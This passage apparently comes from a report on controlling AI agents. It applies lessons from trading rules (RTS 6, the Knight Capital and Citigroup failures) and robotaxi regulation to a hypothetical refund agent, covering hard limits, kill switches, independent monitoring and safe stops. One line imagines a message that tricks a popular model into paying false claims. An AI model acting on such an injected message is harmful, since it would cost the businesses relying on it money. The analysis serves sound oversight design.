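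A rule that changes must be recorded works only if people can't get around it. In January 2025, the hedge fund firm Two Sigma agreed to a $90 million settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, a Two Sigma researcher had modified live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years.

RTS 6 also requires an annual capacity test. The firm doubles its highest message count and its highest trading volume from the past six months, and its systems and controls must cope with the load. If the refund agent's busiest hour in six months brought 500 cases, the retailer would run 1,000 test cases in an hour and check that the $5,000 hourly limit still held and that alerts still arrived on time.

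### Limits on each order and on the total

Before an order reaches an exchange, the firm's software must check it against several limits. The refund agent could have similar ones.

| Trading control | What it stops | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order outside set price limits | A refund above the price of the goods |
| Maximum order value | An order worth an unusual amount of money | A refund above $200 |
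| Maximum order volume | An order for an unusual number of shares | A refund for 50 kettles to someone who bought one |
| Message limit | A flood of new, changed or cancelled orders | Hundreds of refund requests in a minute |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has repeated too many times | More than 40 refunds in ten minutes |

The throttle disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The refund agent pays about 13 refunds every ten minutes in a ten-hour working day, so a limit of 40 per ten minutes would allow for busy periods.

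Firms must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, without waiting to see whether it trades. Otherwise, a program could send thousands of orders while its recorded position was still zero.

The limits must include hard blocks. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can override it, even with a colleague's consent, or avoid it by splitting the order. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a particular blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only if risk management staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It suggests making traders do something deliberate to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order's details.

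Large orders need another check because firms usually trade them in pieces. Suppose a trader wants to sell 10,000 shares but enters 100,000 by mistake. The software splits this parent order into 1,000 child orders of 100 shares. A limit of 500 shares per child order would let them all through. ESMA therefore expects limits on both the parent order and the child orders. It also expects a running total, so that a program stuck in a loop can't sell more than the parent order specified. The refund agent's cumulative limits serve the same purpose when the agent splits a large refund into small ones.

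### Monitoring, stopping and reviewing

The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who don't report to that trader must both monitor the trading in real time. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it doesn't think an IT department has enough authority to challenge them. By this standard, a customer service supervisor couldn't be the only person monitoring the refund agent, but someone in finance could be the independent monitor.

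The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact arrangements, including those outside trading hours.

The kill function must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm needs to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client produced each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. The function can't reverse a completed trade, so RTS 6 also requires a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions, and for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

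Each year, the risk management staff must write a report on the firm's algorithms, controls and compliance. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix the problems it identifies. ESMA wants firms to go through the regulation article by article and state whether they comply with each one, but the firm is still assessing itself.

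### Who holds the controls

Many investors trade through a broker's connection to an exchange. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to control the risks of that connection. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the broker must have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

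The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" over the financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own limit. ZeroCopy, which sells security technology for AI agents, quotes that phrase from the rule and claims that a decentralised AI agent with no off-switch breaks the rule "by definition". That seems wrong, because the rule concerns the broker's controls. A broker could let such an agent send orders and still block them before they reached the exchange.

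ESMA takes a similar view of brokers in Europe. A client may have its own limits, but the broker's must be separate, and only the broker may change them. The payment service has the broker's role for the refund agent. If the company that supplies the agent can also change the payment limits, the retailer no longer has exclusive control over its own money.

A trading firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to test documents and records, and an "unconditional capacity" to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm cannot meet some technical requirements itself because the supplier runs the system. It can rely on the supplier's contractual promise to meet them, but it still answers to the regulator if the supplier doesn't.

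This is stricter than current practice with AI agents. Some agent products have no documented way for a customer to stop a single agent, and a trading firm could hardly use such a product without adding its own way to do so.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the program that split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

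The old code, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop trading once it had filled a parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which was safe only if the old code had been removed. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

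At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems started emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then began sending child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

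Knight had controls earlier in the process, but too few at the router, the last point before the exchanges. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have exposed the error. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

A limit on total exposure could also have stopped the trading. The surplus shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million a second to its unwanted positions, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and that fell behind when trading was heavy. A capacity test that included the monitoring system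 might have revealed the delay.

Knight also had no clear instructions for disconnecting a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old code on those servers to send surplus orders too. The retailer could make the same mistake by restoring an older version of the refund agent before cutting off the agent's access to payments.

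Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked. The reviewers never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that it complied.

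Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its trading losses were about 38 times that amount.

### Citigroup

The Citigroup failure began with a trader's typing error rather than a fault in an algorithm. On 2 May 2022, the trader, who was based in London, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in a basket, a group of orders sent together. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

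A missing data feed hid the mistake. The software couldn't find the unit price, so it used −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

A window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. Hard blocks removed each order worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

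| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects others | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend others during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sell before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

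Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket's value. The trading algorithm spread the sales over the day, which gave people time to intervene. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after they began. By then, an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. London had a soft block at $100 million, which was triggered, but without the data feed it displayed a message that it couldn't find the total. The missing feed therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the figure in the warning. A hard block that failed closed would have rejected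 the basket because it couldn't calculate the total.

Another control suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far after the order arrived, but its threshold was too high. Citigroup had raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. An expiry date on the change would have forced a review.

Both groups of monitors failed as well. The system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, but the team that usually handled them had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade because of staff leave. That desk didn't report the alerts to anyone. Its staff were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The independent monitoring team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader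 had cancelled.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined it a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Within days, Citigroup had restored the 5% threshold and added the missing basket limit.

### What carries over to AI agents

Rules already required both firms to prevent erroneous orders, so copying those rules wouldn't guarantee control of AI agents. ESMA's review of European firms in 2024 found that most had built in pre-trade controls, but their practices varied and were "not always robust". ESMA ordered the review after a 2022 crash in Nordic markets, presumably the one that coincided with Citigroup's mistake. The briefing doesn't estimate how many errors the controls have stopped.

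Still, the two cases are good evidence for putting automatic limits at the last point before an action takes effect. Citigroup's hard blocks worked even though the trader had misread the screen, and Knight had no equivalent limit at its router. *Useful Is Not Governable*, by the newsletter writer meelod, makes a similar argument from the Knight case, in which the firm's system acted faster than the organisation could understand or stop it. It argues that once AI systems take actions, people have to design the conditions under which those actions are possible instead of approving each one.

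According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that reviewing each action is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. Officials were considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which pause trading when the market moves too sharply. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and still didn't know when to disconnect the router, which is a reason to pair a kill switch with an automatic trigger. The refund agent is much slower, so people can review some of its payments, but their review doesn't replace the limits.

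Trading controls also depend on three features of an order: software can check its price and size as numbers, it passes through a few gateways, and the firm can cancel it until it executes. Many of AI agents' actions lack at least one of these features.

| Action | Can software check it as a number? | Does it pass through few gateways? | Can someone cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share order | Price and size | Yes, the broker and the exchange | Until it executes |
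| Refund | The amount, but not whether the claim is true | Yes, if only the payment service can pay | Only if the service delays payment |
| Email | The number of recipients, but not the meaning | Usually the mail server | Only if the server holds it |
| Deleting a file | The number of files, but not their importance | Not if the agent can run any command | Only if there is a backup |

A deployer can sometimes add a missing feature, such as a delay that gives staff time to cancel an action. If the payment service held every refund for 20 minutes, staff could cancel all the refunds issued during the hypothetical 16-minute fault, and the retailer would not lose the $32,000. Most customers wouldn't notice the delay. Holding emails would suit refund confirmations but not a live conversation.

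An agent's other actions are harder to check against a numeric limit. A price collar works because the market supplies a recent price that doesn't come from the algorithm. The refund agent can be checked against the original price of the goods, but software has no comparable number for whether an email is misleading or a deleted file was important. Even in trading, limits can miss market manipulation that uses orders of a normal size and price, so RTS 6 also requires software that looks for suspicious patterns. Its alerts may arrive the next trading day, so they work more like an audit than a block.

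Trading firms have also had little experience with agents that choose their own steps. ESMA describes firms using AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but it requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, which may be difficult with a large language model. A limit on order size works whether or not anyone can explain the model's output. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents.

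In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a researcher who studies rivers and glaciers and had never traded before describes using a coding agent to build a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. His main worry is that thousands of people are building such systems on the same few models, so the systems may make the same mistakes at the same time.

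Trading firms could each stay within their own limits and still push a price down together. Stock exchanges can respond by halting trading for everyone, but retailers have no shared exchange that could stop all their agents at once. If a customer found a message that tricked one popular model into paying false claims, hundreds of retailers could lose money on the same afternoon, and each would have to notice the problem and stop its own agent.

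## How automated vehicles are controlled

A robotaxi controls its own steering, speed and braking among pedestrians and other drivers with nobody in the driver's seat. In that respect it resembles an AI agent more than most trading algorithms do. China and the United States together had about 8,000 private robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

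### Approval and the safety case

European countries require an authority to approve each type of automated vehicle before it goes on the road. The US federal government relies on manufacturers to assess their own vehicles, though states such as California require permits.

Regulators increasingly want a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of a truck that leaves the conditions its designers planned for. To claim that this causes no unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to show that the truck measures those conditions correctly, recognises when it is outside them and then stops safely. Once trucks are in use, the manufacturer can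 track how often these safe stops succeed, and the claim no longer holds if the success rate falls too low.

Some requirements have no pass mark, such as the requirement that a vehicle aim to move steadily within its lane so that it doesn't confuse other drivers. For these requirements, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the manufacturer must show how the vehicle behaves in relevant situations and argue that this behavior is good enough. Because the manufacturer writes the argument, a regulator needs enough expertise to spot claims that the evidence doesn't support.

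The refund agent's owner could ask for a similar document. One of its claims might be that no refund can bypass the payment service's checks. If an auditor found a script that issued refunds without those checks, the owner would know which part of the argument had failed.

### Proving safety by driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated vehicles must drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives m miles without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than r if

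m = −ln(0.05) / r

If r is 1.09 per 100 million miles, m is 275 million miles, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive. This is the same formula used for the refund agent's clean test runs, with miles in place of cases. A death during the test would lengthen it, and a major software update arguably restarts it.

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At human drivers' fatality rate, that distance would result in 0.67 deaths on average, so a fleet with the same rate would have about an even chance of covering it without a death.

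Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be measured sooner. In 2025, Waymo researchers published a study of 56.7 million driverless miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo was studying its own cars, and the result depends on estimates of how many minor human crashes go unreported. The study is still good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on the roads they used, but it is weaker evidence about deaths and no evidence about other companies' cars.

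California's minimum test distance is too short to show that a car is safe. Most cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before the company can apply to run a commercial service. If nobody is hurt in 50,000 miles, the true injury rate could still be 78 times the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. The minimum may keep out companies with hardly any experience, but the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

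Near misses are one source of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs, whose *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and companion pages follow the UN's work on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission test of warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, an analyst could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to tell which was the crash about 88% of the time. The retailer could similarly count refunds that the payment service refused, which will be far more common than refunds that wrongly went through.

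### Limits on where a vehicle may drive

An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intended it to work, such as particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The vehicle must not enter states outside this domain. For example, a robotaxi approved for dry roads in one district shouldn't accept a trip to the next town, and it should stop driving if snow begins during a trip.

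This works only if the vehicle can detect when it has left its domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a system designed for humidity below 90%, on a day when humidity hovers around that figure. The vehicle could cross the boundary many times without detecting it. It might still drive well, but if something then failed, whether it stopped safely could depend on luck.

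The refund agent could have a domain too, say ordinary returns worth up to $200. Software can check the amount, but if a customer mentions in her fourth message that the kettle burned her child, the case has left the domain and nothing in the order record shows it.

California also lets local emergency officials shrink the domain by sending a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). No more of the company's vehicles may enter, and any already inside must leave. The company has two minutes to instruct its vehicles to leave, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out, and a broken-down car can't leave at all. The state's emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy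 Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

Switching off a moving car's driving software doesn't stop the car. In October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test vehicle in California wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a location fault. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign.

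A vehicle therefore needs a way to stop that still works when something else fails. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. It should end in a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The new UN rules call this state a mitigated risk condition.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a failed sensor, a lost radio connection, flash ice and a passenger who interferes. Kröger and Brettin stress that the vehicle may stop somewhere dangerous. The manoeuvre is meant to reach the least risky state available, which on a motorway in fog may be a narrow hard shoulder.

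Individually reasonable stops can also add up to a public hazard. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and these requests had piled up. The refund agent's approval requests can pile up in the same way, but a stopped car can also block a fire engine. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

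Handing control to a person can be riskier than stopping. Yue's agent should have stopped at her first message, but a car at motorway speed shouldn't release the steering because a drowsy passenger asks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, four countries and a road safety group want the UN rules to be clearer about how a car hands over control. Under their proposal, the system would hand over only to someone able to drive, reduce its own control gradually and take over again if the car became unsafe.

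The rules give little detail on how a stopped vehicle gets moving again. EU rules let it leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. A remote operator can request that it move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h but may not drive it. Germany expects the operator to check manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and, if necessary, suggest another. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a vehicle whose fault remains. They also expect operators to make mistakes, because someone who has watched several vehicles through a quiet shift may suddenly have to understand a complicated scene from incomplete data.

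### What vehicles record and companies report

The UN rules require a data recorder for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May proposal for the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. That suits a collision but would miss most of an hour in which a vehicle blocked a junction. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, however, warns in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that requiring too much data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. A short detailed recording around each event, with a sparse log of everything else, would partly address both concerns.

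A reporting rule can also miss unsafe outcomes that it counts as successes. In April, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft UN text required a report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under that draft, a car that stopped on a railway crossing might have gone unreported.

California's new rules come closer to covering this. Companies must report every time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Previously, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of such stops from social media and the news. During testing, companies must also report hard braking. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle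 crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. A car that brakes hard unnecessarily can contribute to such a collision even if the driver behind is legally at fault.

Crash reports are less useful without the number of miles driven. Companies reported 927 crashes to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, in about a year, but that number alone can't show whether their cars are becoming safer, because the fleets are growing. California now also collects the miles these cars drive.

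Police can also give a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates this power from 1 July 2026. The notice carries no set penalty. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not notice if a company fails to forward one. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman says a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He thinks what happens after a notice matters more, and the rules leave that unclear.

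### The UN, British and Californian rules

| | UN rules | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreed in June 2026, with one of the two texts still pending | Law since May 2024, mostly not yet in operation | In force in stages from April 2026 |
| Main test | At least as safe as a competent human driver | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Safety case and test miles |
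| Ways to restrict a fleet | Mostly left to national authorities | Suspend or withdraw authorisation | Limit fleet size, area, hours or weather, or suspend the permit |

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum agreed on two texts with the same requirements. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, which write it into their own law. Regulation 185 is for the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement, under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks.

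Regulation 185 should take effect at the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. With 62 parties, 13 objections would block it, which seems unlikely because those who voted were unanimous. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

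The texts rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on fixed tests. Authorities audit the safety management system. A system that depends on a person to take over must check that she is ready and stop safely if she doesn't respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Some requirements still have no matching assessment method, according to a British paper from September that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

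Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. As of June 2025, the government planned to start small commercial pilots in spring 2026 and implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

### How Cruise lost its permits

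California's DMV used to have no formal way to restrict a company except to suspend or revoke its permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The department didn't want to shut the service down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned safe stop was to pull over out of traffic. As the car pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet and injured her further.

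Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department, the company showed video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown everything. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but had internet trouble, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging to officials who may not have seen it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

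The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, with immediate effect. It cited the risk to the public and the misrepresentation. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in every state. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it paid $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's case over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the service late that year.

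The suspension stopped the vehicles it covered, but it came 22 days after the crash, partly because the regulator depended on the company for the evidence. Requiring the company to hand over the complete recording within a day or so would have helped more than giving the regulator a stronger power to suspend. Britain's Act addresses this problem by making it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator.

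California's new rules also let the department take milder measures by ordering a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a safety driver in each car. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how the company fixed the problem. The American kill switch bill for AI models, by contrast, sets no conditions for lifting an order.

### Correcting a whole fleet

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and recall the vehicles. If the defect is in the software, the manufacturer can often fix it with a remote update.

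Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The company had finished updating the fleet by 17 November, before it filed the recall and faster than anyone could have retrained as many human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars kept passing its buses illegally after the update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses picked up and dropped off children, and Waymo had declined.

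The retailer could make the same mistake by assuming that a fix works because it has been delivered. It should leave the affected claims with clerks until tests and a sample of live cases show that the fix works, which is the same kind of temporary restriction the school district wanted.

### How far the comparison with office agents goes

Each car in a fleet of 3,067 can be in only one place at a time, and people notice when one blocks a street. San Franciscans called 911 about stalled robotaxis long before the state collected data on them. A general office agent might start hundreds of copies of itself in a minute, and nobody may notice a wrong entry in a customer's record for months. Vehicle regulators can therefore rely partly on witnesses, while a company that deploys an office agent has to depend much more on limits, logs and audits.

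Driving is also a single task, its failures can be counted per mile, and there is a long record of how well people do it. Few companies know how often their clerks email the wrong person. The retailer could create its own benchmark by auditing a sample of clerks' refunds the same way it audits the agent's. If clerks wrongly pay 1% of claims, the owner can check whether the agent's error rate is lower. A single error rate would mean little for a general assistant that edits files one day and books travel the next.

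A car can usually brake and pull over, though this sometimes blocks the road. The refund agent has a default that is nearly as good, because the payment service can refuse every payment. An agent partway through moving records between databases has no such default. Cruise's crash shows the risk of making a stopping routine too elaborate. When the agent is stopped, it should do as little as possible until someone has established what state it left behind.

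Some newer driving systems resemble office agents in relying on a single AI model, which does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a path. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need their own rules, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. The operational design domain and the safe stop remain useful for such systems, provided that separate software detects when the vehicle has left its domain and can stop it.
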